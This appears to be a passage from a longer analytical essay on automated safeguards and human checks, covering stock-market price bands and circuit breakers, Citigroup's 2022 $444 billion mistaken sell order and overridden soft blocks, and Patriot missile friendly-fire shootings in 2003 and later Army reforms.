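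Price bands did not prevent these falls because a new one could start each time trading reopened. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 327 affected funds, so trading in each halted about three times on average. At the time, the bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading, which let a large fund fall 10% before each pause. Three such falls in a row would take its price from $50 to $36.45.

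This was a partial recurrence of the flash crash, with prices again falling far below any reasonable value because buyers had withdrawn. The halts slowed the fall, but by stopping trading in individual stocks, they also made the funds that held those stocks harder to value. An automatic halt can work correctly on each stock and still disrupt products that depend on those stocks.

The exchanges then changed how trading resumes. Under the old rules, if the listing exchange could not reopen a stock within ten minutes, other exchanges could start without it, so trading could resume before there were enough buyers and sellers to set a sensible price. The SEC approved a new reopening process in January 2017, and by 2020 the other exchanges waited for the listing exchange to reopen. An amendment approved in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) removed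 the double-width bands at the open.

### The test in early 2020

The narrower opening bands took effect on 24 February 2020, just as fear of the coronavirus began to disrupt the market, so their separate effect is hard to judge. The following weeks did test the whole system, however. Moise compared prices before and after every qualifying halt from January to April. When trading resumes, the price should keep moving in the same direction if the halt followed real news, and reverse if buyers or sellers had only disappeared briefly.

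Prices reversed in 76% of cases for large stocks and 79% for smaller ones, so most halts came when there was a shortage of willing traders rather than new information about a company. The halts may have protected people from trading at temporarily bad prices, or they may have interrupted a recovery that would have happened within a minute anyway. Prices after a halt can't show which happened, because nobody sees what the same stock would have done without the halt.

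Trading also became more expensive after halts. Moise measured the gap between the price people paid or received and the midpoint of the best bid and offer. Compared with stocks that had reached or crossed a band without halting, the gap widened in both larger and smaller stocks, by about six times as much in the smaller ones. A stock that fails to recover within 15 seconds is probably in more trouble than one that does, so some of the extra cost may have come from that trouble instead of the halt.

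Moise nevertheless concluded that circuit breakers had prevented market crashes during the pandemic. That is possible, but the study had no comparable market without breakers, and it mostly measured their drawbacks. Its recommendations are better supported, and include setting each stock's bands according to how much its price normally moves and giving smaller stocks more than 15 seconds to recover.

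A later dispute showed that price reversals can mislead. In 2023 the exchanges proposed narrower bands for about 2,000 exchange-traded funds, partly because prices usually reversed after trades that the narrower bands would have blocked. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) found an error in the method. For example, if someone sells at the best bid of $9 while the best offer is $11, and neither quote changes, the midpoint stays at $10. The exchanges' method would have counted the difference between the $9 trade and the $10 midpoint as a recovery. With a better method, one measure of reversals dropped from 74% to 52%, "little better than chance". The SEC rejected the proposal, also noting that about 20 heavily traded funds dominated the figures for all 2,000.

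The pandemic also set off the circuit breakers that stop the entire market. Exchanges adopted these in 1988, after the 1987 crash, and had used them only once before, in October 1997. Since 2013, they have halted trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 7% breaker triggered on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, on the 16th one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly each time and that every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Price swings were unusually large on those days but subsided soon after trading resumed. The group concluded that the mechanism "worked as intended" and had apparently calmed the market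 without causing harm.

The first half of that verdict is well supported, but the second is less certain. A halt begins at an extreme moment, so some calming would be likely without one, just as accidents tend to fall after an unusually bad year. The group's members represented the exchanges and their self-regulator, with advice from large trading and investment firms, so they were evaluating breakers that their own organizations ran. The index also closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, which isn't a failure because the breakers are supposed to give investors time to think, not to keep prices up.

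One part of the response still depended on people. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, did not receive the automatic halt signal. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. They did this about a minute after each trigger, which is quick for a person but much too slow to stop every market at once. Traders traded roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays.

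### Rushing to trade before a halt

A circuit breaker can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt may sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later. If many do this, they push the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

There is some evidence that the prospect of a halt makes people trade sooner. Moise and Flaherty describe a laboratory experiment that found this effect, although prices still reflected the available information. They also cite Goldstein and Kavajecz, who studied the 1997 market-wide halt and found that traders sped up as a halt became more likely and withdrew their orders once it began. With only one halt to study, though, it is hard to tell a rush to trade before the halt from ordinary panic.

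The best-known warning comes from China, where new market-wide breakers in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both triggered on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breakers that night.

China's two triggers were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock sellers in until the next day, so waiting to sell was risky. In the United States, the first two triggers are six points apart, and the second halt also lasts only 15 minutes. None of the four US halts in March 2020 was followed by a second halt the same day. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell, so the two days don't show how much of the fall the breakers caused. But Draus and van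 Achter argue in a 2016 working paper, also cited by Moise and Flaherty, that badly chosen triggers had produced runs in both countries.

Short halts give people less reason to rush, but they may not be long enough to restore order. On Nasdaq in 1997 and 1998, stocks that reopened after five minutes had larger price swings and higher trading costs than those that stayed closed until the next morning. Today's five-minute pause is a compromise between limiting the rush and allowing time to restore order.

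### Less human review of bad trades

Before the bands existed, the main protection against absurd prices was review by exchange staff. At a trader's request, staff would review a trade and cancel it if they found it "clearly erroneous", meaning its price was too far from the market. Because the review came after the trade, the delay could create new losses. Suppose someone buys a share at $30 during a sudden fall and sells it at $48. If the exchange then cancels the purchase, that person has sold a share they don't own and may have to buy one at $50, which turns an $18 profit into a $2 loss. Traders who fear this may stay out of a falling market, when buyers are most needed.

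In September 2010 the exchanges gave their staff less freedom to depart from fixed numerical limits when deciding which trades to cancel. In 2022 they went further and largely ended these reviews for trades inside the price bands during normal hours. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq BX, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), Nasdaq BX justified the change by arguing that the bands offered better protection because they prevented bad trades, and that traders would benefit from knowing their trades would stand. It also cited the narrower bands at the open, which had closed one of the larger gaps in the automatic protection.

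Reforms after automation failures usually add a human check, but the exchanges added an engineered control first and cut back the human check nine years later, once the control covered most of the same risk. Staff can still review trades in securities that the price bands don't cover, trades that a technical fault allows outside the bands or during a halt, and some trades made under bands set from a faulty reference price.

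The bands fail when the reference price is wrong because the system has no independent measure of a company's value. Nasdaq BX gave the example of a company that combines every ten of its shares into one. If the old shares closed at $5, the new ones should be worth about $50. But if the first trade is at $5, the system sets bands of $4.50 and $5.50 around it. The calculation is correct, but every trade inside the bands is at about a tenth of the proper price. An employee who knows about the change can use $50 as the reference and cancel the trades. The bands depend on valid data, as the stall protection on Air France 447 did.

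### Faulty bands and overnight trading

On 3 June 2024, the company that publishes the bands for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange issued faulty ones. It said in a statement in The Stack that a new software release may have caused the fault. The faulty bands halted up to 40 stocks, as Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* reports, before the company switched to a second data centre that was still running the old version.

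During the same incident, some investors bought Berkshire Hathaway shares for about $620,000 per share below the normal price. *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett’s Berkshire Hathaway shares* (Pringle, 2024) reports that the exchange cancelled those purchases. So the remaining human review was useful two years after exchanges had narrowed it, although this was an easy case because it took little judgement to see that a 99% discount was a mistake.

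Apart from such faults, the system now runs with little human involvement. In 2025 it recorded 97,195 limit states, or about 390 a day, and 11% led to pauses. Asking a person to judge each limit state within 15 seconds would likely cause review fatigue. The number of pauses rose from 8,787 in 2024 to 10,763 in 2025, but the LULD Plan Operating Committee saw no need to adjust the bands. As with Tesla's attention warnings, the count alone is not enough to determine whether anyone was safer.

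Exchanges plan to give people a larger role when they extend trading through most of the night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start date for price bands between 9 pm and 4 am. The bands will usually be 20% above and below recent prices, or $40 and $60 for a stock trading steadily at $50, and will stay fixed all night. Staff at the listing exchange will decide whether to halt a stock that hits a band, as trading will not pause automatically. A halt will last for the rest of the overnight session.

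One reason for this caution is that few people trade at night, so an automatic system like the daytime one might stop stocks constantly, as it did with smaller stocks in 2014. The wide bands will still block the most extreme prices automatically. But a stock could fall 19% on a mistaken order without touching them, and protection would then depend on staff noticing and on reviews after the trade. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) confirms that Nasdaq will apply its rules on clearly erroneous trades during the night session. The exchanges intend to collect data on overnight trading before they propose permanent rules. It would be useful for that data to include how long staff take to halt a stock after it reaches a band, since the daytime system allows only 15 seconds.

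## Overridable trading warnings at Citigroup

A price band limits the damage once a mistaken order reaches an exchange. Banks also have controls to stop such orders before sending them. At Citigroup's London trading arm, many of these controls were soft blocks, which traders could dismiss. In May 2022, one of its traders accidentally entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Two UK regulators investigated: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises their conduct. The PRA also examined the four years before the error, so its findings cover several incidents at one firm and the reforms that followed them.

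### The 2018 approval rule

In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citi. To do this, Citi had to place offsetting orders to buy and sell that number of shares at the day's closing price. The orders had no price limit, and both exceeded the exchange's €20 million maximum for a single order, so the exchange rejected them. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the electronic execution desk, which watched for such rejections, noticed only the rejected purchase in time. It split the purchase in two and got 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no sale to balance them. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citi lost $2.7 million.

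Citi responded by requiring a senior desk head to approve any order without a price limit and by changing its software to check orders against each exchange's size limit. The approval could stop a risky instruction, but a desk head would have had little reason to expect that the exchange would reject both orders and that colleagues would resend only one. The size check addressed that problem more directly. The PRA describes no repeat of this sequence up to May 2022, but the software change alone could explain that. The PRA doesn't report how many orders the desk heads refused, so it is unclear how closely they checked them.

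### Dismissed warnings and editable limits

Citi's Delta One desk sells products that track shares or share indices, and trades the underlying shares to offset its risk. It entered these trades in a program called PTE, which had hard and soft blocks.

In August 2020 Citi's internal auditors found that managers in its European share-trading business weren't checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE. The auditors warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market. Citi's compliance staff reported the same problem in October. Because nobody reviewed the overrides, managers couldn't tell which warnings were useful and which ones traders always dismissed.

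The following month, a Delta One trader was hedging a $12.5 million basket of shares when PTE displayed a warning about price limits. The trader closed it and sent the orders. The warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied a limit meant for clients' orders to Citi's own trades, and nobody had told the desk. The trader noticed the problem only when the orders were slow to go through, and Citi made a small loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared so often that closing it had become routine. Citi quickly fixed the limit, but in 2022 the pop-up still let traders dismiss long lists of warnings without reading them.

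Some traders could also change the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a program that quotes prices to clients. A risk committee was supposed to approve each change, but the traders didn't know this. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, but a limit that traders can raise at will gives little more protection than a soft block. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, recommends setting software permissions so that traders can't relax limits without authorisation.

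Automatic controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citi's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated one in another system, and a bug also disabled several other checks. Four months later, the software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client's trade. Citi's monitoring staff received no alert because the bug had disabled the control that would have triggered one. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citi had stopped the orders by 14:45, after sending more than a million. At that rate, Citi sent about 650,000 of them after the exchange noticed.

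### The $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a client asked Citi to sell contracts tied to a world share index. A Delta One trader planned to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The PRA's account and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) document the error almost minute by minute.

Because of scheduled leave, the team that normally monitored Citi's own algorithmic trades handed the job at 08:48 to the electronic execution desk, which usually monitored clients' orders. The monitoring team was already short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year.

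At 08:54 the trader entered the order directly in PTE because a spreadsheet tool for building stock baskets was unavailable. They typed 58 million into the box for units of the index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that should have displayed the total value. The price feed for that field was down, so PTE used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

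PTE displayed 711 warnings in one window at 08:56. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages, and the rest were soft blocks. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and stated only that the total "cannot be found" because market data were missing. Missing data had weakened both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up.

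The window offered "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override. PTE's hard blocks still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation window then showed the correct total for the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The PRA valued the orders generated for execution in CitiSmart, Citi's algorithmic trading system, at $196 billion. The FCA found that CitiSmart rejected seven of these orders because of missing data or closed markets, which left $189 billion for the algorithm to sell.

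Selling began at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, 284 alerts appeared on the electronic execution desk's monitoring system, one for each order above $25 million. The system showed that they all came from the same trader, but the covering staff did not escalate them. As share prices fell, the staff called other trading desks, searched the newswires and answered clients' questions, but they didn't initially connect the fall with Citi.

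At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing rapidly, when it should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. By then Citi had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million on the incident.

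A second monitoring team emailed the electronic execution desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. Nordic shares fell further, with the main indices dropping between 6.5% and 8% before recovering within about seven minutes, according to the exchange's statement in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Exchange staff tried to reach the head of trading Citi had listed as a contact, but that person no longer held the job.

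### Which controls worked

The FCA's figures make it possible to compare the controls.

| Control | What it stopped |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders in PTE | 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft blocks in PTE | Nothing |
| Final confirmation window | Nothing |
| CitiSmart's checks on incoming orders | 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling had begun | 242 orders worth $163 billion |
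| Two monitoring teams | Nothing |
| Trader's look at the risk system | All remaining sales |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the order by value. This was partly luck, since the seven rejections depended on gaps in the data and on markets that happened to be closed. The algorithm also limited the damage by spreading its sales over the day. Sales averaged about $100 million a minute, so a phone call to the trader two minutes after the alerts appeared would probably have prevented most of the sales.

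This incident can't show how often the soft blocks caught errors, and they may have stopped many smaller ones. Managers could have learned more by reviewing which orders traders cancelled and which warnings they overrode, as the auditors' 2020 findings implied.

The FCA criticised the pop-up's design because traders could override all the soft blocks without scrolling through them. Linklaters suggests that the window may have trained traders to dismiss warnings. A clearer window would probably help, but the final confirmation was already fairly clear, with the number of orders and their correct total in a short table, and the trader still approved an order more than 3,000 times too large. One likely reason is that the trader had just seen what looked like the right total and saw no need to check again.

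The risk system gave the trader better evidence because it calculated Citi's exposure separately from the order screen, and the trader knew roughly what the figure should be. The discovery was still partly luck, because the trader had opened the system to check a colleague's work.

The electronic execution desk's failure is the closest thing to a recurrence in these four years. In 2018 the same desk had overlooked an important alert in the same monitoring system, which did not then link related orders or rank alerts by size. Citi had recognised that it needed to prioritise alerts. By 2022 staff could see that the 284 alerts belonged together, but someone still had to realise what they meant while the market was falling and clients were calling.

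A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped this order without any of these human checks. Citi's New York desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but Citi had never introduced it in London. London's hard limit of $2 billion applied to each stock separately. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so the limit let many of them through.

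London also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have stopped the entire basket if Citi had applied it to the algorithms too. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Staff had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years.

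### New limits, fines and later problems

Citi cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million on 5 May 2022 and restored the 5% price threshold the next day. On 13 May, 11 days after the incident, it added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, a protection that New York had used for nine years. The same day, it extended the 95% volume limit to orders for the algorithms.

The new limits would stop the 2022 order even if the trader dismissed every warning again, but smaller mistakes could still get through. A trader who typed one extra zero would create a $580 million basket, far below the $4 billion limit and worth less than $2 million per stock on average. Catching that mistake would depend mainly on the trader noticing a soft block. Citi could lower the basket limit, but this would also interrupt more genuine trades. It could instead make traders type the intended dollar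 value a second time and have PTE reject the basket if its own total was very different.

The PRA fined Citi £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on revenue since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citi's Frankfurt unit about €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Nasdaq's Stockholm and Helsinki exchanges imposed smaller fines.

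Citi argued in the Helsinki case that improving its controls afterwards did not prove they had been inadequate before. The exchange's disciplinary committee agreed, but still found the original controls inadequate because one trader had been able to bypass several warnings in a row. The committee described the original slip as "quite easily recurring", which is a good reason not to rely on traders being more careful.

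A Citi spokesperson told Fortune that the firm had immediately strengthened its systems and controls. An independent review ordered by the PRA concluded that the first fixes would help prevent a similar incident. But it found that Citi tested each trading system separately and did not follow a test order through all of them. The PRA noted that such a test could include a mistaken override, to check whether later systems would stop the order. Citi planned to finish the remaining repairs by the end of 2025.

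In November 2026, International Business Times' *Citi Forced To Inject Capital After Underestimating Risky Assets By $35 Billion* (2026) reported an error involving an unauthorised internal model at Citi's British securities unit. Butcher, in *This could be good news for Citi people worried about imminently losing*, quotes Citi as saying that it had added capital and that the unit had met the regulatory minimum throughout. The error concerned how Citi recorded trades and measured their risk, whereas the 2022 error concerned how traders entered orders, so it was not a repeat. But it suggests that other weaknesses in Citi's controls remained after the bank fixed its order limits. The parent bank was also still under US regulatory orders in October 2026, when PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) reported that the bank hoped to submit an audit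 by early 2027 and have the orders lifted.

Linklaters concludes from the two UK notices that regulators now expect hard blocks on the value of a basket and on each stock order's value, share of normal trading volume, and price. Other firms may have similar gaps. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that the EU's markets regulator found that most investment firms had such controls, but often implemented them differently and not always robustly.

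## Patriot missile crews after the 2003 friendly-fire deaths

A Patriot battery fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. Its crew may have less than ten seconds to find a mistake, compared with the about 15 minutes Citi's trader had while software carried one out. In 2003, US Army Patriot crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Commanders added a human check after the first shooting, but it failed to prevent the second. The Army then spent years trying to give crews more control. Much of the public information about that effort comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on it.

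### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object and follows it as a "track". Software then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software also assesses whether the object is friendly, based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew watches the tracks on screens inside a van. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force controls when they may fire.

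In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats, but the battery fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and the software is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of interception. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away from the war confident in the system. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people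 developing Patriot and its training. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

### The two shootings

In March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence, and killed both airmen. *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (New Lines Magazine, 2026) reports that inquiries found failures on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had not identified it as friendly, and the Patriot crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shooting.

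Commanders wanted another check before any further launch, so they had batteries switch their launchers to standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher would not fire until someone returned it to "ready".

Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director, who was coordinating the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

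The new check required a human action before launch, but the person taking that action didn't realise it would launch a missile. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

A separate approval step would have avoided this confusion, but it might not have saved the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the engagement of a misidentified track. They are presumably referring to the Tornado, because the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode.

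An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and warnings about it didn't reach crew training. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board also criticised the training for "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

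After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews fired no more missiles during that phase of the war. They had almost no chance to repeat the mistake, so the lack of further incidents doesn't show that anyone's judgement had improved. Hawley points out that it was also lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because getting permission could have taken longer than a missile's flight.

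### What the 18% figure means

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles, which they intercepted, and two were the friendly aircraft. The Army considered this 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable.

The estimate is also very uncertain. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two mistakes in 11 engagements would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the true rate. The real uncertainty is greater, because both mistakes happened in one short campaign with the same software and training.

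The 18% figure is the share of launches that turned out to be mistakes, so it also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If US crews had intercepted 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%, but friendly pilots would have been no safer. A better measure of their exposure is the number of friendly flights within a battery's range. If there had been 10,000, the loss rate would have been 1 in 5,000.

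The small number of engagements also makes reforms hard to judge. Even if the true rate of friendly losses were still 18%, there would be an 11% chance of 11 engagements in a row without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen would take 15 in a row under similar conditions, since interceptions with no friendly aircraft nearby provide almost no evidence about the risk to pilots.

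The inquiries were still useful because the investigators could identify specific faults in the software, orders and training, and these were worth fixing whatever the true rate was.

### More control for the crew

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That October the laboratory's team, which included Hawley, recommended that the Army reconsider what it automated, what operators did and how command worked, so that soldiers made the final decision to fire. The team also recommended that the Army develop much greater expertise in its crews.

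The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made similar recommendations a month later. Hawley quotes its call for a "man-in-the-loop" approach, with operators aware of each engagement and able to control it. The board also wanted training to include confusing situations and surprises. The training recommendation has some experimental support, since trainees who had seen an automated aid make mistakes later checked more of the evidence themselves.

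The laboratory's 2007 report covers roughly the first three years of work on these ideas. Hawley later described a five-year effort in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). One result was Weapon Safe, a feature that replaced the improvised use of standby and required an operator to consent explicitly to engaging a track.

| Setting | What the crew has to do | What happens if nobody acts |
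|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Approve the engagement | The battery holds fire |
| Automatic | Stop a mistaken engagement | The battery fires |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Return a launcher to ready | The battery holds fire, but a launcher fires once it is ready |
| Automatic with Weapon Safe | Consent to the engagement | The battery holds fire |

Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the launch at the F/A-18 when the director gave the order, because preparing a launcher no longer meant firing it. Someone would still have had to decide whether the missile on the screen was real, and a crew that trusted the classification might have consented to the launch a few seconds later.

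The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in the van to a larger team at battalion headquarters that had better information about the surrounding airspace. For this to work, the team had to decide more accurately and still decide fast enough. The Army tested the idea in 2006, along with new software meant to correct faults exposed in 2003.

That test is the best available evidence on recurrence, because the crews faced simulated versions of the original problem. According to Hawley, friendly-fire shootings like those in Iraq, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". So the new software and command arrangements did not reliably prevent repeats among these crews.

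It is less clear whether the changes helped. The crews had completed their scheduled training without meeting its performance goals, and the organisers rewrote some test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Nobody could tell how much of a bad result was due to the equipment rather than the crew. A better test would have trained crews to a set standard first, then compared the old and new arrangements on the same scenarios.

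### Why the training reforms faded

To demonstrate better training, the laboratory and the Army's air-defence school set up simulators with expert instructors and had soldiers from a working Patriot unit practise difficult parts of the job repeatedly, with feedback. Hawley's 2011 article reports positive results but gives no figures. Units could then acquire the simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

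This happened partly because the Army had a procedure for fixing faulty equipment but none for fixing inadequate training. If a test exposed a hardware fault, the Army's independent evaluator could require the programme's manager to plan a fix, and then check progress. The evaluator had no such power over the commands responsible for training. In 2006 the evaluator concluded that the upgraded system required more skill than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley writes that the request to release the software to units barely addressed these problems.

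Personnel rules also made it harder to build expertise. Hawley estimates that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army routinely moved people on sooner, so a unit could lose a crew it had trained well. In a later test, reported in 2011, the Pentagon's head of operational testing again found that Patriot needed more expertise than the training standard called for.

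By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added oversight to the decision to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question a classification. However, Hawley found that training was not substantially longer and that operators still didn't stay in the job long enough. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

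Hawley was assessing what became of his own recommendations, so he had reason to be disappointed that they were only partly adopted. But the Army's board of inquiry, its evaluator and the Pentagon's testing office had also concluded that crews were undertrained. The evidence for that conclusion is therefore stronger than the evidence that his preferred training would have prevented the shootings.

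### When a person is present but the system decides

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may be able to stop a launch, but they need a reason to do it. An expert might know which friendly flights are due, which aircraft the software tends to misidentify, and what a false track caused by interference looks like. A novice with ten seconds to decide may have only the label on the screen, and will then approve whatever the software recommends, so semi-automatic mode gives almost the same result as automatic mode after a short delay.

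The crew is effectively a rubber stamp, since it catches almost none of the system's errors. US forces had long required "positive human control" of weapons like the Patriot, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined it. Officials could claim to meet the requirement by having "a warm body" at the controls.

His argument explains the failures well, but he doesn't say how often trained or untrained crews catch the system's errors. The Army could measure this by adding friendly aircraft and false tracks to ordinary simulator sessions. It would also have to count how often crews failed to fire at real missiles.

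Hawley now doubts whether anyone can be "adequately trained" to supervise such a system, because people are bad at staying alert through long, uneventful watches. He also accepts that automatic mode is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because approving each shot could overwhelm crews. When there are fewer missiles and many friendly aircraft, holding fire by default makes much more sense.

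### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot from ships and has similar automatic modes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty and told them to treat training as never-ending.

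But scepticism about the equipment doesn't always protect aircraft. Under the same manual, sailors had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it failed to answer the electronic query and time was short. That rule would have done little to protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like the Tornado.

The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships and had received intelligence warning of an attack. The crew overruled correct information, as Waymo's remote assistant did with a stopped school bus.

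In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aviators survived. The Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the shootdown, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025). The finding supports Hawley's emphasis on training and shows that a service can have a demanding training doctrine without giving every crew that training.

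These cases can't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. Ships and land batteries face different threats, and each service has only a few known mistakes. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft within range and how often crews correctly fired or held fire.

### The F-15s shot down over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Kuwait operates Patriot batteries, so this looked like a repeat of 2003.

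Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired on the three U.S. F-15Es. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, describes reports that a single fighter launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible ...* adds that the damage to one F-15E was consistent with an air-to-air missile. The original military statement did not specify Patriot, and a country's air defences can include fighters.

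A New Lines Magazine article on the dangers of AI weapons, published on 5 March, mentioned the fighter report but described a Patriot missile as the more likely cause and linked the incident to the 2003 shootings. That was premature. If a pilot fired the missiles, the case isn't a recurrence of the Patriot failures and can't show whether Weapon Safe or better training works.

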